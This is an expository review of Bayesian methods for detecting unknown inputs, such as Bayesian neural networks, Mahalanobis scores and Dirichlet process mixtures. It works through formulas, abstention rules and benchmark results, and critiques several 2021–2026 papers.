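# Bayesian detection of unknown inputs beyond images: text, tables and sensor data

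## How does a Bayesian method decide that an input is unknown?

A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed list, which has no entry for "none of these". A neural network does this by computing one number per label and applying the softmax function, which turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A network trained only on cats and dogs will therefore divide all the probability between those two labels, even when the input is a photograph of an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the airplane may happen to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, in which case the network returns a wrong label with high confidence.

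An *unknown input* is an input of a kind that the training data did not contain. Much of the literature calls it *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The airplane is an example of *semantic shift*, a change in what the input is. In *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same and only the look or the recording changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Abstention*, or *rejection*, means declining to predict. *Open-set recognition* means labelling inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent from training.

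A Bayesian method can abstain whenever its highest probability is low, but this helps only if unknown inputs get low probabilities. In *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*, McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025) note that networks often assign 90% probability to wrong answers. Their method, developed on images, looks for a reliable gap between a Bayesian network's confidence on familiar classes and on unseen ones (say 0.85 against 0.65), and flags inputs whose confidence falls on the low side.

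Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well, but they can give quite different answers on inputs unlike that data. A Bayesian method keeps all of these settings, weighted by plausibility, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

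### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

The calculation starts from a *prior* $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weight settings $w$ before any data come in. Each setting assigns some probability to the labels in the training set $D$. Multiplying that probability by the prior, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, gives the *posterior*:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid f(x_i; w))$$

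Here $f(x_i; w)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. A network whose weights have such a distribution is a *Bayesian neural network*, or BNN. To predict the label of a new input $x$, it averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability. The result is the *predictive distribution*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid f(x; w))\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

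This integral can't be computed exactly for a modern network because the network has too many weights. Practical methods draw a limited number $S$ of weight settings from a distribution that resembles the posterior, run the input through the network with each setting, and average the $S$ outputs. The methods differ mostly in how they obtain the settings.

*Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The *Laplace approximation* starts with an ordinary trained network. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the method as centring a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and setting its width from the local curvature, so the Gaussian is narrow where a small change in a weight would make the fit much worse. Practitioners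 often apply the method only to the last layer to save computation.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs even less compute. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani observed in the mid-2010s that leaving it on at prediction time is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. Each pass then runs through a different random sub-network, and the passes serve as the posterior samples. The only change to training is the addition of dropout layers.

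*Deep ensembles* train several networks separately from different random starting points and average their predictions. This requires several full training runs, plus storage and running time for every member, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that BNNs have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. According to the survey, this is because the usual variational approximations stay around one peak of the posterior, whereas separate training runs can reach qualitatively different solutions. Deep ensembles may therefore represent the posterior better, even though they are less explicitly Bayesian.

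All of these methods need the sampled settings to agree on known inputs and disagree on unknown ones. This happened in an experiment in the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), which held one class of handwritten digit out of training and then showed it to an ensemble of BNNs. The ensemble predicted similar-looking digits, but with low probabilities and a large spread across samples. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this disagreement. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a thought experiment with only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. A little data is enough to identify the right one, and the posterior then has no disagreement anywhere, even in regions without data.

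### Uncertain predictions and improbable inputs

"Using probability distributions to detect unknown inputs" can describe two quite different procedures.

A *prediction-based score* is a number computed from the label probabilities of one network or many posterior samples, and it increases as the prediction gets less certain. Two examples are one minus the highest probability and the entropy of the predictive distribution. The entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely.

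A *density-based score* measures how improbable or distant an input is compared with a model of the training data. It uses either the input itself or the network's internal representation of it, usually the values in the last hidden layer. The common Mahalanobis score, for instance, fits a Gaussian to each known class in the representation space, then measures a new input's distance to the nearest Gaussian, adjusted for that Gaussian's shape. It does not use label probabilities.

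A Bayesian neural network (BNN) used in the ordinary way can flag an unknown input only from its predictions. Its posterior is a distribution over weights, which describe how labels depend on inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, but not which inputs are common, $p(x)$. An input can therefore be very improbable under the training distribution and still get a confident prediction on which networks sampled from the posterior agree.

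Density-based scores can also miss unknown inputs, though they seem more direct. A representation trained to separate cars from trucks may lack the features that distinguish a dog from both, so the dog can be represented close to the trucks. Modelling the raw inputs avoids that problem but has another. Li and colleagues give an example in which known data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown data follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data gives −2 and +2 the same density, so a density score cannot tell them apart, although −2 is almost certainly known and +2 is the most typical unknown value. The ratio $p_{\text{unknown}}(x)/p_{\text{known}}(x)$ would separate them, but its numerator is unavailable when no unknown inputs have been seen yet.

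### Splitting the entropy

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The input may not contain enough information to determine the label, as with a blurred photograph, and more training data would not help. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*. Or the training set may have had too few relevant examples. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would reduce. Only epistemic uncertainty has an obvious connection with unknown inputs.

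Posterior samples make it possible to estimate the two separately. Write $H$ for entropy and $p_w$ for the label probabilities under weight setting $w$. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big] + I(y; w)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, an estimate of the aleatoric part. The remaining term, $I(y;w)$, is the *mutual information* between label and weights, which is how much we would expect to learn about the label if we were told the right weights. It serves as the epistemic part and is zero when all samples make the same prediction.

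With two labels and entropy in bits, the split works out as follows.

| Predictions of the posterior samples | Average prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| all (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction and the same total entropy, so a score based on the averaged prediction can't distinguish them. Mutual information can, because it is high when the samples are each fairly confident but disagree, as in the middle row, and low when every sample gives the same even odds, as in the top row. The bottom row shows a good prediction on a familiar input, but the airplane produces the same result when all the samples rely on the same misleading feature, so no prediction-based score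 can distinguish those two cases.

### Two rules for abstaining

A score still needs a rule for when to abstain. The classical rule, from Chow (1970), is to abstain when the expected loss of the best available prediction exceeds a fixed loss for abstaining. If every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$, the method abstains when the highest label probability is below $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and $c = 0.2$, where the classifier predicts only when one label has a probability above 0.8.

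Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known. The usual Bayesian version substitutes the predictive distribution, so the expected loss includes both noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose excluding the noise by using *regret*, the gap between the loss of the learned predictor and the loss of the best predictor possible if the true parameters were known. Since they are unknown, the rule averages regret over the posterior and abstains when the average exceeds a penalty $\delta$. Under cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimise in training, this expected regret is the mutual information from the table, which gives a decision-theoretic justification for using that quantity.

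For right-or-wrong loss, the expected regret is the average of the samples' highest probabilities minus the highest probability in the averaged prediction. Suppose both costs are 0.2. In the top row of the table, the expected loss is 0.5 and the regret is 0, so Chow's rule abstains, but the regret rule predicts because no predictor could do better on this input. In the middle row, the expected loss is again 0.5, but the regret is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so both rules abstain.

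The difference is starker in the linear-regression example that Franc and Paplham use. Inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $0.5x + 1$ plus noise with variance $v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$. The learner is given the noise formula and estimates the slope and intercept from ten points. Under squared loss, the total uncertainty at $x$ is the noise variance $v(x)$ plus a term $E(x)$ for the uncertainty about the line. $E(x)$ is small near the training points and grows with the square of the distance from them.

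At $x = 0$, the middle of the data, the noise variance is 2.66. With an abstention cost of 2, the total-uncertainty rule abstains there, and more data would not change that. The noise alone exceeds 2 for every $x$ above about −1.1, which covers about 87% of the inputs from this distribution. The regret rule, with a cost of 1, uses only $E(x)$. If we treat the noise as constant and ignore the prior, $E(0)$ with ten data points is roughly 2.66/10, or 0.27, so the rule predicts. At $x = 4$ the same rough calculation gives about 4.5, so it abstains. In this example, the total-uncertainty rule therefore rejects most of the familiar inputs, while the regret rule rejects the unfamiliar ones.

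There is still little evidence for the regret rule. Franc and Paplham tested it only on simulated data, using cubic curves instead of lines and 3,000 repetitions. It had the lowest regret at every training-set size, which gives some support to the derivation but is unsurprising, since the rule minimises regret. With little data, the two rules behaved almost identically.

Regret also has a conceptual limit, because it compares the learned predictor with the best predictor in an assumed family, which must contain the true one. If a cat-and-dog classifier is given an image of an airplane, no predictor in the family has a right answer. A small regret then means only that training on more cats and dogs would not change the prediction.

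Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the two rules as cases of a family of rules that abstain when $(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E$ is too large, where $A$ is the aleatoric part and $E$ the regret. Setting $\lambda = 1/2$ gives the total-uncertainty rule, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the regret rule. They also show that the best possible score for detecting unknown inputs is the density ratio described above, which is outside this family and does not depend on labels or losses.

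### AUROC and FPR95

Most studies report how well a score separates known from unknown inputs, and two measures dominate.

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one. For example, five known inputs with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 and four unknown inputs with scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 form 20 pairs. The unknown input has the higher score in 18 of them, all except 0.5 and 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.9. Ranking every unknown input above every known one gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't show how well a system would perform at a particular threshold.

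*FPR95* is the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, but papers set that threshold differently. Suppose there are 100 known and 20 unknown inputs. Paplhám and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 19 of the 20 unknown inputs (95%), then count the known inputs flagged by mistake. If there are 30, the FPR95 is 30%. Li and colleagues set it so that 95 of the 100 known inputs pass, then count the unknown inputs that also pass. If 8 of the 20 do, the FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better under both definitions, but the same score on the same data can give both figures, so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

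Neither measure reflects how rare unknown inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is unknown, an FPR95 of 30% under the first definition means about 300 false alarms for each unknown input caught.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used three other image sets as unknown inputs. With mutual information as the score, dropout, Laplace and deep ensembles all reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87, and on any one set of unknown images the three methods differed by less than 0.04. The choice of score could matter more, since dropout's AUROC fell to about 0.70 with a score that registers only disagreement about the top label.

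A method's performance on one task is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret and again by how well they detected unknown inputs, using CIFAR-10 test images each labelled by about fifty people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unknown images resembled the known ones and 0.04 when they did not. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, when the task was to predict age from face photographs.

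## What was shown on images, and what did the methods rely on?

McDougall and colleagues look for a gap between a network's average confidence on known classes and on unknown classes, which they call the *confidence delta*. The larger the gap, the easier it is to fit a cut-off between the two averages.

Their network consists of layers trained by variational inference. The weights have a *spike-and-slab* prior, here a weighted sum of two normal distributions, one concentrated near zero and one wider. This keeps most weights close to zero while a few can become large.

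The images came from four standard sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FMNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (K49) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, the network was trained on seven of the ten classes and then tested on all ten. Other experiments mixed two sets before choosing the unknown classes, so a digit could be the unknown in a task that also included clothing.

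The difficulty of such a test depends partly on how many classes are unknown. A common measure of this is *openness*:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2C_T}{C_R + C_E}}$$

Here $C_T$ is the number of classes in training, $C_R$ the number the system should recognise, and $C_E$ the number of all existing classes, known and unknown. If every class is known, the three numbers are equal and openness is 0. With seven known and three unknown classes, it is $1 - \sqrt{14/17}$, or about 9%. The percentage understates the share of unknown classes, since even five known and five unknown classes give only 18%. Openness also depends only on the number of classes, so in a task about cars, an unknown truck counts the same as an unknown frog, although the truck is presumably much harder to reject.

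Most of the work went into the architecture. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, made little difference. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, made the confidence levels erratic. Dropout helped because it lowered confidence by only 1–3% on known classes but by 7–8% on unknown ones. McDougall and colleagues suspect that dropout leaves the network with less information to use when an image is unfamiliar, but they did not test this. The delta was largest with seven layers and dropout, so they adopted that configuration and trained it for fewer than ten passes through the data.

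With this network, average confidence was clearly higher on every known CIFAR-10 class than on any unknown class, and the authors suggest 70% as a possible cut-off. On K49, the known classes averaged well over 90%, but confidence on the unknown classes was also higher than on CIFAR-10, so K49 probably needs a different cut-off. Averaged over the mixed colour and greyscale sets, accuracy was about 0.865, recall was 0.88, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86.

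### Tuning with the unknown classes in view

These results show that a confidence gap can exist on images. But the unknown classes influenced the tuning, so the results are much weaker evidence about a class that nobody considered while building the network.

An early network confused the digit 5 with pictures of sandals, which have similar lines and a lot of empty space. McDougall and colleagues checked which labels the network gave when it was unsure, plotted the spread of probabilities for individual images, and reworked the layers. Afterwards, an unseen 5 got probabilities that barely reached 0.5. This is sensible debugging, but a digit that has guided the design is no longer a fair test of it. They also chose the seven-layer network because it had the largest difference between known and held-out classes, and set the 70% cut-off by comparing the averages for both groups. A fair test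 would need further classes that nobody looks at until the design and the cut-off are fixed.

Class averages are also a poor guide to how many unknown images a cut-off would reject. Suppose the average confidence on an unknown class is 0.65. If every image scores about 0.65, a cut-off of 0.70 rejects them all. If half score 0.95 and half score 0.35, the average is the same, but half of the images pass. The paper reports neither an AUROC nor the share of unknown images that the cut-off would reject, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The accuracy figure doesn't help, because accuracy in the tuning experiments meant correct labels on known classes.

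The comparison with rival methods is not very informative either. McDougall and colleagues compared their accuracy of 0.865 with 0.75 for a network with a modified output layer, also on CIFAR images. They compared their F1 of 0.86 with 0.9 for a support vector machine (SVM) on letters and digits and 0.8 for another method on motion-sensor data. They took the rival scores from earlier papers instead of running the methods on their own images. The SVM and motion-sensor scores are also for the highest openness tested, whereas the Bayesian network's scores are averages over all openness levels. A separate chart adds ship sounds, fish photographs and data on nuclear plant faults.

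The authors also argue that openness hurts their network less than it hurts the SVM. They report that the network's F1 falls by 0.4 over an 18-point range of openness, while the SVM's falls by 0.8 over 12 points. Those numbers must be misprints, perhaps for 0.04 and 0.08, because the same paper shows the SVM still at 0.86 when openness approaches 14%.

It is also unclear how much the distribution over weights contributed. The seven-layer dropout configuration also worked best for a network with ordinary weights and a probabilistic output layer, so dropout and depth may explain much of the gap.

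### The missing term in Bayes' rule

McDougall and colleagues were arguing against a view they found in earlier work, that Bayesian methods are unsuited to open-set recognition because Bayes' rule needs a complete list of classes. For a class $k$ and an input $x$, the rule is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

The sum in the denominator must include every class the input could belong to. Suppose the term for "cat" is 0.0002 and the term for "dog" is 0.00002. If those are the only two classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.91. If a third, unlisted class has a term of 0.02, the probability of "cat" is just under 0.01. Nobody can calculate that third term without knowing what the class is, and leaving it out means assuming the class doesn't exist.

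A BNN avoids this problem during training because it applies Bayes' rule to weights. Its denominator is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, which does not involve unlisted classes. This integral is hard to compute, but that is a separate difficulty, and variational inference avoids computing it. The paper conflates the two denominators. But the objection does apply to the network's output, because the predictive distribution has no term for "none of these".

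The authors reply that the network can treat unknown inputs as highly corrupted data. This comparison is only partly right, because a corrupted image still belongs to one of the listed classes. A smudged 5 is still a 5, and low confidence is appropriate because some of the information is gone. A clear photograph of a ship has lost no information, but if "ship" isn't on the list, the network's confidence depends on how much the ship happens to resemble the listed classes.

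The paper has examples of both outcomes. When the tuned CIFAR-10 network was first shown a ship, the probability of every label stayed below 0.6, which is consistent with the reply. For an image of a 5, the early network gave one wrong label a probability that ranged from 20% to 76%. The experiments did not include corrupted images, so they can't show whether a network responds to unknown and corrupted inputs in the same way. Treating unknowns as corrupted data is best read as a working assumption that held for many of the images tested, but it does not supply the missing term.

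### Reserving probability for a new class

The standard Bayesian way to supply that term is a *Dirichlet process mixture*, a model of data in groups that sets no limit on the number of groups. Statisticians call such models *nonparametric* because the number of parameters can grow with the data. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, apply one to the internal representations of an already trained image network. The network keeps its single set of weights and only the model of its representations is Bayesian, so the result is a density-based score.

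Suppose there are $N$ training examples, $N_k$ of them in class $k$. Before looking at the next input, the model gives class $k$ a probability of $N_k/(N+\alpha)$ and a new class a probability of

$$\frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the user sets. With $\alpha = 1$ and $N = 999$, the probability of a new class is 0.001. With $\alpha = 10$ it would be about 0.01. It shrinks as training examples accumulate, but never reaches zero.

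Once the model has the input $x$, it multiplies these probabilities by how well each class accounts for it:

$$p(k \mid x, D) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid D_k), \qquad p(\text{new} \mid x, D) \propto \alpha\, p_0(x)$$

The density $p(x \mid D_k)$ averages over the posterior for the parameters of class $k$, given its training examples $D_k$. The density $p_0(x)$ averages over the prior, so it applies to a class with no examples. If $\alpha = 1$ and $N = 999$ again, and $p_0(x)$ is 10,000 times the size-weighted average density under the known classes, the odds in favour of a new class are 10,000 to 999, a probability of 0.91.

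Every term in the denominator now has a value, which answers the normalisation objection, but the result is only as reliable as $p_0$. Linderman and colleagues estimate the prior from the known classes, which in effect assumes that new classes are spread through the representation space much as the known ones are. That seems reasonable for one more animal species among a thousand, but less so for an X-ray uploaded by mistake.

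### The relative Mahalanobis score

This mixture model turns out to be closely related to a score that was already in common use. The ordinary Mahalanobis score starts from the squared distance between $x$ and the mean $\mu_k$ of class $k$:

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(x) = (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which all classes share, describes how the features vary within a class. Dividing by it gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features vary more.

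The trouble is that an input can be far from every class because of a feature that has nothing to do with the classes. The *relative* Mahalanobis score corrects for this by fitting one more Gaussian to all the training data together, ignoring the labels. If $\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$ is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the score is

$$C(x) = \max_k \big[\mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \mathrm{MD}_k(x)\big]$$

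and a low value suggests an unknown input.

Suppose there are two independent features, each with a variance of 1 within every class. The first separates the classes, so its variance over all the data is much larger, say 16. The second has the same mean in every class, so its overall variance is also 1. An input that is 4 units from the mean in the second feature adds 16 to both distances, which leaves their difference unchanged. An input that is 4 units from the nearest class mean and 6 units from the overall mean in the first feature adds 16 to $\mathrm{MD}_k$ but only 36/16 = 2.25 to $\mathrm{MD}_0$, so the score drops by 13.75. The relative score therefore detects unusual values only along directions that separate the known classes, and it would miss an unknown class that differs only in the second feature.

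The score has an interpretation in terms of probability. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance, minus half the log determinant of the covariance, minus a constant. Write $g_k$ for the density of the Gaussian for class $k$ and $g_0$ for the density of the background Gaussian. Subtracting one logarithm from the other and doubling gives

$$2\big[\log g_k(x) - \log g_0(x)\big] = \mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \mathrm{MD}_k(x) + \log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$$

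The determinants are the same for every input, so they don't affect the ranking. The relative score therefore ranks inputs by how much better the best-fitting known class explains them than the background does.

The mixture model makes a very similar comparison. With $\bar N$ for the average class size, its log-odds that an input belongs to some known class are

$$\log \sum_k \frac{N_k}{\bar N}\,\frac{p(x \mid D_k)}{p_0(x)} \;-\; \log\frac{\alpha}{\bar N}$$

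Linderman and colleagues prove that the sum nearly matches the relative score, after halving and shifting by a constant, when the classes share a covariance, are equal in size, have many examples each, and are far apart compared with their width. The remaining gap is at most about $\log K$ for $K$ classes (2.3 for ten classes), because the mixture adds up the evidence from all classes while the relative score uses only the best one.

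The number $\alpha$ appears only in the last term. Changing it moves the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC stays the same. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the probability reserved for a new class was sensible.

### Results on OpenOOD

The shared covariance is a simplification. Linderman and colleagues found that covariances differ among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by more than sampling error would explain. They therefore tried mixtures in which every class has its own covariance, with a prior that pulls it towards the average. The "full" version estimates whole covariance matrices. The "diagonal" version estimates only the variance of each feature, and the "coupled" version adds a factor that scales all the variances of a class together.

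They tested these on OpenOOD, a benchmark that pairs each set of known images with sets of unknown images that are either similar to it ("near") or dissimilar ("far"). The figures are AUROC scores.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.758 | 0.863 |
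| Mahalanobis | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.927 |
| Mixture, full | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.909 |
| Mixture, coupled | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

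Subtracting the background distance helps a lot on CIFAR-100, where the plain Mahalanobis score is not far above chance on near unknowns. The mixture with a shared covariance is practically identical to the relative score on both CIFAR sets, as the theory predicts.

The more flexible mixtures give mixed results. The full version is the best on CIFAR-10, by about 0.01, but on near ImageNet unknowns it is almost 0.1 worse than the relative score. It might overfit because the ImageNet representations have 768 features, so its 1,000 full matrices have about 590 million entries, against 768,000 variances in the diagonal version. The coupled version gains 0.01 on near ImageNet unknowns and loses about 0.02 on far ones. It also labels known images less accurately, at 76.5% against 80.4% for the shared Gaussians. On CIFAR-100, none of the three flexible versions beats the relative score.

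Linderman and colleagues got clearer gains in simulations with two features, ten classes and only twenty examples per class, when the shapes of the classes differed a lot. Those simulations favored the method, because the unknown points came from exactly the distribution the model assumes for new classes. On real images, the Bayesian view has so far helped mainly by explaining why the relative score works and what it assumes.

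### Small training sets

A prior should matter most when there is little data. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, comparing a BNN with an ordinary network of the same architecture on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits, they trained both networks from scratch and gave the BNN a prior that was a mixture of two Gaussians, much like the spike-and-slab prior above. For the photographs, both networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and these weights were also used to set the BNN's prior.

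Each task used four other image sets as unknowns. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four sets, with entropy as the score. For the BNN, this is the entropy of the predictive distribution over 500 posterior samples.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BNN | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 digits | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
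| 5,000 digits | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 photographs, pre-trained | 86.1% | 88.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With 500 digits, the ordinary network did slightly worse than chance. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, its AUROC was 0.15, so it was usually more certain about these characters than about digits. The BNN also labelled many more digits correctly, so part of its lead at this size may come from being a better classifier. The result for 5,000 digits is more convincing, because the two networks were almost equally accurate and the BNN still led by 0.16.

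On the photographs, the lead shrinks to less than 0.01. Raina and Schmah report the spread of results across the four unknown sets but not across repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be chance. The experiment can't isolate why the lead shrank, because the images, architecture, prior and pre-training all changed. The obvious explanation is that pre-training already gives the ordinary network good features, which leaves the Bayesian treatment little to add.

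Mutual information should in theory suit unknown inputs better than total entropy, but it did unexpectedly badly on the photographs, with an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.90 for 1,000 digits. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which for the photographs was a single Gaussian per weight, and suggest that a more flexible prior would represent the uncertainty better. They did not try both priors on the same images. Hofman and colleagues got much better results with mutual information on CIFAR-10, using other approximations to the posterior, so the failure is not a general property of the score or of these photographs.

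The best results came from scores based on *logits*, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Raina and Schmah average each logit over the posterior samples and then compute a score from the averages. With 1,000 digits, using the largest logit as a measure of familiarity gave an AUROC of 0.94 for the BNN and 0.50 for the ordinary network.

Their own score uses all the logits. It is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, plus the corresponding distance within the closest class, minus the average of the distances within the other classes. For example, a familiar digit at distance 1 from its own class and 9 on average from the others scores 1 + 1 − 9 = −7. An unfamiliar character at distance 5 from the closest class and 7 on average from the others scores 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. With 1,000 digits, this score also reached 0.94 on the BNN, against 0.87 on the ordinary network.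 At a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown images, it still flagged 20% of the familiar digits.

However, the Bayesian advantage depends on the score. With plain nearest-neighbour distance, the BNN was ahead by about 0.01 on 1,000 digits, and the ordinary network was marginally ahead on the photographs. The BNN is also slower because it uses 500 samples, taking 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for inference compared with 0.002 to 0.03 for the ordinary network.

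### What other data would have to provide

All three studies benefit from using images, because every input is a grid of fixed size, filled with numbers that can change gradually. A slightly darker photograph of a frog still shows a frog, and the network can learn to represent it close to the original. Gaussians and nearest-neighbour distances rely on similar inputs having similar representations. In contrast, sentences vary in length, and there is no value halfway between two words. A medical record may combine measurements with categories and blank fields, so researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two patients.

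The methods also need features in which unfamiliar inputs stand out. Linderman and colleagues used features from networks trained on the full image sets, and note that OpenOOD rankings change with the network that supplies the features. Raina and Schmah used ImageNet weights for their photographs. McDougall and colleagues trained from scratch, but needed a long manual search to find layers that produced a usable gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Where no suitable pre-trained network exists, building the feature extractor may be harder than building the detector.

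Finally, unknowns for testing are easy to obtain with images. McDougall and colleagues removed whole classes, while the other two studies used separate image sets, and it is fairly clear which images count as unknown. The choice of unknowns still affects the result. In Raina and Schmah's photograph experiment, the largest averaged logit reached an AUROC of 0.98 when the unknowns were pictures of textures, but 0.85 when they came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. A hospital could likewise leave one diagnosis out of its training records, but the patients it most needs to detect may have a rare form of a listed disease, or two diseases at once, and it isn't obvious whether those patients should count as unknown.

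## Does a Bayesian model become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs in any kind of data?

A Bayesian method developed on images will detect unfamiliar text or tables only if its posterior samples give different predictions for them, and Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that they will. The likelihood, the part of the rule that comes from the data, is the probability of the training labels given the training inputs. It lowers the probability of weight settings that give wrong labels, but it doesn't measure how common the inputs are. Including a factor $p(x_i)$ for each training input wouldn't change the posterior, because the factor is the same for every weight setting and cancels when the posterior is normalized.

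Away from the data, the samples therefore disagree only as much as the prior allows. This depends on the *function prior*, meaning which functions from inputs to outputs the prior makes likely. Suppose $f$ is a function of one number and we measure $f(0)$ exactly. If the prior allows only constant functions, this measurement determines $f$ everywhere, so the posterior has no spread even at $x = 1000$. If the prior allows only functions that repeat every 2 units, the posterior has no spread at 2, 4 and 6. If it favours smooth functions whose distant values are unrelated, the spread grows as we move away from 0. All three posteriors follow correctly from their priors, but only the third can be used to tell that an input is far from the data.

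### The function prior of a neural network

It is hard to tell which functions a prior over weights favours. Very wide networks are easier to analyse because, under a suitable weight prior, they behave like a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its *kernel* $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula.

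Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, used this to study detection without the errors of approximate inference. They started with the RBF kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly function values become unrelated as the inputs move apart. After training on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance of the function value at a new input $x$ is

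$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x$. Since $k(x,x)$ is 1 everywhere, the variance starts at 1 and falls only near training inputs. With a single noise-free measurement at 0 and $\ell = 1$, it is 0.22 at $x = 0.5$, 0.63 at $x = 1$ and 0.9999 at $x = 3$. The sum resembles a common density estimate that puts a Gaussian bump on each training input and adds up the bumps. With this kernel, the uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the inputs, even though the model was only learning to predict outputs.

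Common networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Under the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance depends on the input, and the covariance between two outputs does not depend only on the distance between their inputs. This is easiest to see in a network without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. Multiplying the input by 10 then multiplies the output by 10, so $f(x)$ determines $f(10x)$, however far apart the two inputs are.

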